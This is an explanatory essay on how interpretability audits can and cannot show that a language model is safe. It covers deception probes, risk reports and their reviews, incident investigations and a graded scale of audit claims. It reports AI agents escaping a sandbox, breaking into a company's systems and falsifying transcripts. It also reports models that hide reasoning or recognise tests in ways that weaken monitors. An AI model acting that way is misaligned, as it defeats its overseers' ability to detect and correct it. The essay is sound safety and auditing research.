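| Signal | Active on deceptive answers | Active on honest answers | Chance of deception if it stays quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
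| Feature labelled "deception" | 10% | 1% | 9.2% |
| Probe in situations like its tests | 95% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Same probe in an unfamiliar situation | 50% | 1% | 5.3% |

The labelled feature would miss 90% of deceptive answers, so an auditor would learn little when it doesn't flag an answer. The absence of a flag from the probe is much more informative, but only while the probe's measured accuracy still applies. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in situations outside those used to develop the probes.

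### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Developers eventually have to combine their evidence into a judgement about the whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, focusing on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company rated this risk low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

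A central claim in the argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means a serious problem that affects the model's behaviour across many situations and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic gives four supporting claims and states its confidence in each.

| Source of evidence | How likely it makes the problem |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
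| Experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if its sources are independent. Four independent sources that each cut the odds of a problem to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their starting value. But two of the sources, the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models, both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. A model that could hide misbehaviour would undermine both, and the remaining two would cut the odds only to 1/9 of their starting value.

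Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 combines an assessment that found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals with an argument that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

Internal evidence could contribute most by reliably detecting unspoken plans or unspoken recognition of a test, which would make it harder for a model to pass an assessment by hiding something. Anthropic says in the limitations of its August report that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. It also warns that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

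### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its support

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) distinguish whether the risk was low from whether Anthropic had shown that it was.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

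The last point most weakens the argument from finding nothing, because a method that would miss a dangerous model provides little reassurance when it finds no problem. METR could still consider the models safe enough because its main reason for doing so did not depend on the assessment.

The reason for a conclusion also determines how long it remains valid. If a model is considered safe because it lacks certain abilities, that conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable successor, even if the training is otherwise the same. If researchers had shown that the model had no harmful aims, they would have more reason to expect a successor trained the same way to be safe, although someone would still have to check.

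Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

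### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators already know what the model did and want to know why. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into them. One investigation concerned tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 9 of 43 test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

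Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much work it takes to support a claim that nothing else went wrong. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million this search flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

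This search found the four known cases again, which is evidence that its method can detect such incidents. Finding no others is therefore stronger evidence that no similar incidents occurred, but it is still weak evidence about incidents that look different from those four. The search examined what models did rather than their internal activity, but an auditor who reports that no deceptive activity appeared inside a model should likewise show that the method detects known cases of deception.

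Internal evidence seems to have played no part in the public account of one of the most serious AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page account does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

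The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts, so the public explanation depends heavily on records that the agents wanted to change and had researched how to falsify. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skillful ones. It also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable only because nobody read it. But the reports don't prove that nobody at OpenAI looked inside the model earlier, and current tools might not have revealed much about such a long and complicated episode.

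### The case for requiring internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly expect developers to show things that behavioural tests cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one in every test produce the same results, so more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart.

They call an assurance fragile if independent evaluators can't reproduce the check, or if the measurements don't support the claim. The claim may still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for less demanding claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

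They don't think interpretability is mature enough to fill the gap alone. They propose that the outside evaluators who already get voluntary access to models before release should also receive evidence from probes, activation patching and comparisons of the model before and after training. Most of these evaluators now lack the access to weights and internal activity that these methods require.

The argument is strongest for a model that hides its aims without ever making a mistake. Real models make mistakes, so a varied set of tests may catch one that hides its aims imperfectly, which is why Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities matters so much. The argument also applies to internal tests, which help only to the extent that they would detect what behavioural tests miss.

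### The case against relying on mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers will ever have mechanistic explanations good enough for this purpose. In the AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he compares AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems that scientists study mainly through large-scale patterns because tracing every small part would be hopeless.

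He also objects that a model's weights can take up terabytes, while people need an explanation short enough to keep in mind. Any explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. He cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, as an example of limited returns. Researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

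The point about unusual cases is hard to answer when someone uses a short explanation to approve a whole model, but it has less force against audits limited to a narrow question, such as whether a model recognised a test. Hendrycks himself supports methods that look for larger patterns of activity associated with traits such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Such methods still need testing on each model, since Li, Dai and colleagues found that removing a direction identified in one copy of a model can make another copy worse.

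### A useful but unreliable safeguard

Nanda used to think interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, but he no longer expects either interpretability or behavioural tests to do so for systems far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be confident that they hadn't.

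One possible answer is to build a system from only the parts that researchers understand. But current explanations are far too incomplete for this, and even when an explanation seems complete, important details can be hidden in the exact strength of each feature. Nanda also acknowledges that large numbers of capable AI researchers might eventually find much better methods.

He still thinks interpretability is worth using because it can catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal monitor misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 6% of dangerous models will get past both. But if the monitor also misses every model that the tests miss, the figure will still be 20%. How much internal evidence helps therefore depends on how often the two methods miss the same models, which we can't work out from their separate miss rates.

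Anthropic's interpretability team takes a similar position in its December 2026 update. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also says the team wants to improve internal monitors soon because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning goes unwritten, monitors that read only text will miss more of it, which increases the need for internal monitors without making them more accurate.

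### Whether auditors have relied on familiarity

None of these audits, as published, relies on the claim that a model is safe because its mechanism looks familiar. The internal findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave auditors reasons to trust the test results less. Anthropic's broader arguments that risk is low combine many kinds of evidence. The worry that a familiar mechanism will mislead auditors is inferred from experiments on people who weren't auditors and from the weaknesses of the tools.

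It is reasonable to worry that a convincing description will make auditors stop looking too soon, because the newest tools produce explanations that are especially easy to accept. A description such as "the model suspects that this is a test" sounds like a report of someone's thoughts, and checking whether the model's activity has that meaning takes extra work. Readers can learn from published audits which checks the auditors ran, but not whether they would have kept looking if the description had been less convincing.

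## What an interpretability audit can claim

An auditor can use the same words to make a weak or a strong claim about a mechanism. Saying that an addition program "carries" could mean that one component matters on the sums tested, or that the program will never miss a carry. Evidence for the weaker claim is easy to get, but evidence for the stronger one is usually unavailable.

### Six grades of claim

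The scale below combines requirements from several sources, but none of them proposes the scale. The example wordings describe the adding program and use invented test results.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Permissible wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A component matters on the inputs tested | Ablation or patching on a stated sample, compared with the same intervention on other components | "On 1,000 two-digit sums, disabling this component made 45% of answers wrong. Disabling random components made 2% wrong." |
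| 2. A named algorithm describes the process on those inputs | Interventions on the intermediate steps, with matched controls, a random-network baseline and at least one rival algorithm | "On these sums, the intermediate steps fit carrying and do not fit estimating the total." |
| 3. The account predicts behaviour on stated new inputs | Predictions written down before the test, on inputs where rival accounts disagree | "Carrying correctly predicted the answers to 500 five-digit sums, including 100 with long chains of carries." |
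| 4. It covers most of the behaviour | The share explained on a sample that represents actual use, with the remainder stated | "Carrying explains 99.99% of random six-digit sums. We cannot explain the rest." |
| 5. No other mechanism produces a given harm | A defined set of possible mechanisms, and a search of it with a known detection rate | "Our search finds 90% of faulty routines that we plant. It found none here." |
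| 6. Behaviour is provably bounded | A proof that covers every input in a stated set | "The program correctly adds at least 99.99% of pairs of six-digit numbers." |

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) asks for the comparison with other components, because a circuit isn't specific to a behaviour if disturbing other parts of the network changes the behaviour just as much. The random-network baseline and the rival algorithms come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also asks researchers to report how much their best explanation leaves out. The matched controls come from Quirke's tests of attention heads, and the rule for new inputs follows Biderman and colleagues' advice on testing predictions.

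The requirement for absence claims combines two sources. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a claim must rule out every alternative in a defined set. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for security incidents, it checked that the search found the incidents already known. The requirement for a proof comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

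The order is rough, and a stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. Someone could prove the 99.99% bound in the last row by running every sum, without learning anything about the mechanism. A guarantee about average accuracy also can't replace an absence claim. The adding program meets the bound even though it contains a faulty second routine, and the bookkeeper who doubles amounts would still get wrong answers.

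### A call for auditable interpretability

Lan and colleagues want auditing to become a task of its own. They are motivated by the dispute over how small networks do group multiplication, in which both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. Recurring lessons would become guidelines. Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions and warn readers when someone refutes one.

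In an imagined audit, auditors review a study of a medical model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study used patching to identify the components responsible. The auditors check the prompts, rerun the main experiments on new ones and get similar results. Then they notice that the study recorded only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with "non-urgent" instead, several components that seemed important have no effect or push the model towards "non-urgent".

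This can happen because other outputs also take up probability, so both answers can become more likely at once. If patching raises "urgent" from 10% to 20% and "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%, the probability of "urgent" has doubled, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely. Repeating the same measurement would not reveal the problem, because it would give the same result. The ten-step procedure Lan and colleagues suggest for patching studies therefore includes repeating the analysis with other measures, prompts and random seeds.

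The proposal also includes grades, but they measure only whether a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. An auditing program would use ablation results to estimate how necessary each connection is, give the circuit a score between 0 and 1, and convert the score to a letter from A to E. If a carrying circuit earned an A on two-digit sums, the grade would not be evidence about six-digit sums.

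There is also a checklist for circuits. A language model checks a written explanation of the circuit for clear evidence on ten points, such as whether the circuit is sufficient for the task and whether the researchers ran a random baseline. In a toy example about the indirect-object circuit, the explanation passed eight. It lacked evidence that the result held across random seeds, and the researchers had not explored ties, where two parts look equally safe to remove and the choice between them affects the final circuit.

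Checking whether a text reports a type of evidence is much easier than judging whether the evidence is good. The medical study would have passed the checklist item on causal tests because it reported patching results. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### Disclosing what an experiment assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a claim about causes. For patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. The table gives their main examples in simplified form.

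| Method | What researchers usually report | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes as expected | Whether a dormant or parallel pathway caused the change |
| Adjusting a sparse autoencoder feature | The model's behaviour changes | Whether the feature is a basic unit of the model's activity or one of many ways to divide it up |
| Causal abstraction | An algorithm's variables match the network's activity | Whether the search for a match produced it |
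| Probing with ablation | Removing the information has a certain effect | Whether the same information also exists elsewhere |

They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, which strategy identifies the cause. The main text should list the assumptions and the evidence for each. Authors should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss which of the paper's conclusions would still hold if the main assumptions failed.

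Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover four types of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None fully tested whether its causal claim could be false, although three included a partial check. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the measure separate from the causal claim, and both were about how interpretability methods fail.

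One person did the coding, so two others examined 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved. But they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally appear in the main text. The check of 30 papers is therefore evidence about what abstracts disclose. The smaller check did cover main texts, but it is too small and selective to show how common the problem is.

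### Testing against rival hypotheses

*Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified model that researchers estimate from data. They have to choose which questions it should answer, which explanations they would accept, and how to measure error. An explanation *e* then has an average error:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

Here *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The residual risk is the lowest average error that any acceptable explanation achieves. If it is high, all the candidates are inadequate, including the most familiar one.

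For example, "carries in every column" and "carries out of only the first three columns" both have zero error on two-digit sums, and the paper recommends reporting both. When at least one explanation fits perfectly, removing questions can't reduce the number that do, and may increase it.

Even if an audit reports every surviving explanation, a reader won't know how likely each one is. Barez and colleagues list this as an open question.

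### What an absence claim costs

He, Wu and colleagues calculate the minimum number of experiments needed to support a claim about a mechanism. It depends on α, the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, and *D*\*, the information an average experiment provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. A method that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/*D*\* experiments on average. With α at 5% and *D*\* at 0.01, that is about 300 experiments. If *D*\* is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

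They applied this to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a task more than 90% of the time. To test it, they copied the heads' output from one prompt into another and checked whether the model switched to the answer that suited the first prompt. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

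Showing that a small set of heads is enough takes only one example, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. About two interventions per pair were enough, because a pair that works more than 90% of the time would fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time. But the number of sets grows quickly with their size, from 165,600 pairs to 31.7 million sets of three in a model with 576 heads.

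It is even harder to show that a model has no harmful mechanism. There is no finite list of possible mechanisms for deceiving users, as there is for pairs of attention heads, and no set task to test them on, so an auditor can't check every possibility. Auditors can partly address this by planting known mechanisms and reporting how many the search finds, although mechanisms that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. To report the result honestly, an auditor would state the type of mechanism they looked for, where they searched and the detection rate.

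### Guarantees that do not need recognition

Claims about sets of heads don't require anyone to recognise what the heads do. Other researchers have looked for proofs and estimates that don't depend on this kind of recognition either.

*Compact proofs.* Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A network's only attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, and then copies what it attends to. They used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without running all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows averages over 151 networks.

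| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with no explanation | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The separate pathways through the network | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so an unfaithful explanation produces a weaker guarantee, however convincing people find it. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, whichever method produced it.

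Assuming the worst also makes the approach hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices, each simplification introduced a small error, but the proof had to allow for the most damaging way the errors could combine. The bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does no harm".

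Ladner and Althoff study replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers interpret in place of the original model. For a given sentence, they define a region of internal activity meant to include the effects of replacing words with synonyms. A verification program then proves a limit on how much the replacement's output can differ from the original's within that region. On GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and tended to grow in later ones.

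Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, the program could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. The proofs cover one layer at a time, and the regions come from samples of activity at that layer, so the proofs don't yet connect a change in the prompt to the final output. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful replacement may have no feature for a particular unsafe behavior. An auditor who sees no such feature active therefore can't rule out that behavior.

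*Heuristic estimators.* In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) would accept a well-founded guess where a proof is infeasible. Mathematicians often reason this way. Roughly one in a billion whole numbers near *e* to the power of a billion is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers there should include about 1,000 primes. We can reasonably be confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take an impossible amount of computation.

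A heuristic estimator would be a program that makes such guesses about any formal expression, given a set of arguments. For example, it could estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all 20 digits bring it to the correct total, 78. Christiano and colleagues argue that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If *G*(*Y* | π) is its estimate of *Y* given the argument π, then *G*(*Y* − *G*(*Y* | π) | π) should be 0, because the estimate should already include a correction for any error the estimator can predict.

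For a neural network, *Y* might be the rate of some harmful output. The estimator would treat parts of the calculation as independent unless an argument connected them, so it would not assume that small errors combine in the worst way. But its accuracy would depend on the arguments it was given. If the only argument about the adding program were that it carries digits, the estimator would have no basis for predicting errors when the endings match.

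The general estimator was still hypothetical in 2024. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, has since demonstrated a specialised method that is more efficient than random testing on one type of simple, untrained network.

| Route | What it provides | Largest models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of claims about sets of heads | A claim with a known error rate | 7.6 billion parameters |
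| Compact proofs | Guaranteed minimum accuracy | One-layer transformers and other small networks |
| Formal bounds | A limit on a replacement's error | Single layers of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Heuristic estimators | A best guess without running samples | Wide, untrained networks without attention |

The auditing method that works on the largest models supports the narrowest claims. No method yet guarantees anything about the overall behaviour of a commercial chatbot.

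### Safeguards against familiarity

People will therefore keep interpreting mechanisms themselves, and familiar ones will keep looking convincing. Lan and colleagues warn researchers that models may not prefer elegant algorithms and may stop learning once a simple shortcut gives the right answers. Auditors can easily forget this warning when the evidence seems to fit, so an audit also needs rules that apply whatever the auditor thinks of the mechanism.

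Before testing, researchers should write down what they expect the model to do if it uses the recognised strategy, and include inputs on which that strategy should fail. The indirect-object algorithm, for example, should fail on sentences that repeat both names. Carrying gives the right sum on every input, so researchers can instead predict the particular error that an intervention should cause. Gurnee and colleagues predicted a line-breaking error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that this is feasible in commercial models.

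Auditors should run the whole analysis on a random network as a baseline, including the step where someone recognises a strategy. Randomising one block of layers helps show whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and testing a partly trained copy can show whether the pattern appeared before the ability it is supposed to explain.

An audit should state what remains unexplained and measure it for each input, because a ratio of averages can hide large errors. The isolated indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on some sentences and underperformed it on others. With the right mix of such sentences, these differences would cancel out and give a faithfulness score of exactly 1. The audit should also report a separate figure for the inputs that matter most to users, such as the bookkeeper's.

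Finally, some readers should judge the evidence before they see the label. One researcher could replace "carry detector" with "component A" and give a colleague the intervention results, several candidate algorithms and some results from randomised networks. The colleague would choose the algorithm that best fits the results, or none, and say how confident they are before learning the proposed answer. None of the proposals above requires this, and nobody has shown that it improves audits. The case for it rests on the experiments in which people accepted explanations without checking them well, and on Bolukbasi's annotators, who found patterns in random directions as often as in real neurons. An experienced reader may still guess the label from the design of the experiments.

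### Rewriting a claim about names

The claim "The model finds the indirect object by removing repeated names" goes beyond its evidence. "The model" could mean any model, but the original study examined GPT-2 small. "Finds the indirect object" describes a general grammatical ability, but the researchers used sentences with a particular structure. "By removing repeated names" suggests that this is the whole method, which Nainani and colleagues ruled out using longer sentences.

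Lin and Liu use the same study to illustrate their disclosure rules. The rules would have required the paper to state that its circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel pathways, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The first statement is false for the longer sentences, where the model uses connections that the published circuit lacks.

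A version that the evidence supports would be:

> We tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat one of two names. On these sentences, a circuit of 26 attention heads reproduces about 90% of the model's average preference for the other name. The results of intervening on these heads fit a three-step description: detect the names, suppress the repeated one and output the other. This conclusion assumes that disabling the rest of the model does not remove pathways that matter. The description fails when both names are repeated. The model still tends to prefer the right name in that case, and we cannot fully explain why. We make no claim about other kinds of sentence or other models.

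This audit claims that the components matter and that a named algorithm describes them on the inputs tested. It also reports that a prediction failed on new inputs. It does not claim broad coverage or that no other mechanisms exist.

The restriction to one model is necessary because models that perform a task about equally well can use different numbers of heads to do it. He, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seeds. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. At the final word, it took at least three heads to carry the answer more than 90% of the time in GPT-2 small, but only two in each of the others.

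The new version is much longer and harder to remember, which is a disadvantage. But it would show someone who wanted to rely on the model which sentences to test first.

### Whether the standard costs too much

Many of these checks take little extra computation. *Dead Salmons* points out that some random baselines need at most one extra run of the model, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty from activity they have already recorded. He, Wu and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 interventions to confirm that removing a single direction of activity would stop a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests.

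An audit that skips the checks can accept false claims. Auditors usually measure each candidate circuit on a batch of prompts and accept a claim if any candidate scores above the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because one of many candidates can easily pass by luck.

The objection is much stronger for absence claims, proofs, and checks that require retraining a model. Nobody will train five copies of a commercial chatbot to see whether a circuit reappears. In those cases the auditor can make a weaker claim, because the standard requires only that the wording match the evidence, not that every audit reach the top of the scale. Lin and Liu's disclosure rules similarly exempt papers that make no causal claim.

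### Whether behavioural tests face the same gap

Behavioural tests also cover a limited set of inputs, and researchers often overstate what the results show. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how people evaluate language models and their safety. It cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Another study it cites found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separate the best models well.

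The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to hold both kinds of evidence to the same standard. "The model refused 98% of these 500 requests" is a sound claim, while "the model is safe" needs much more support. But a weakness in behavioural tests doesn't strengthen a claim about a mechanism. A behavioural test at least measures the behaviour people care about, whereas someone who starts from a mechanism must also show that it controls that behaviour.

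Internal evidence can still settle questions that behavioural tests cannot. He, Wu and colleagues built one network whose units feed back into each other and another in which signals only move forward. The two behave identically at a chosen delay between input and output, so testing their behaviour at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit did so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. However, the researchers knew both candidate mechanisms in advance and could calculate how that unit would behave under each, which is rarely possible when an auditor suspects that a chatbot has a hidden aim.
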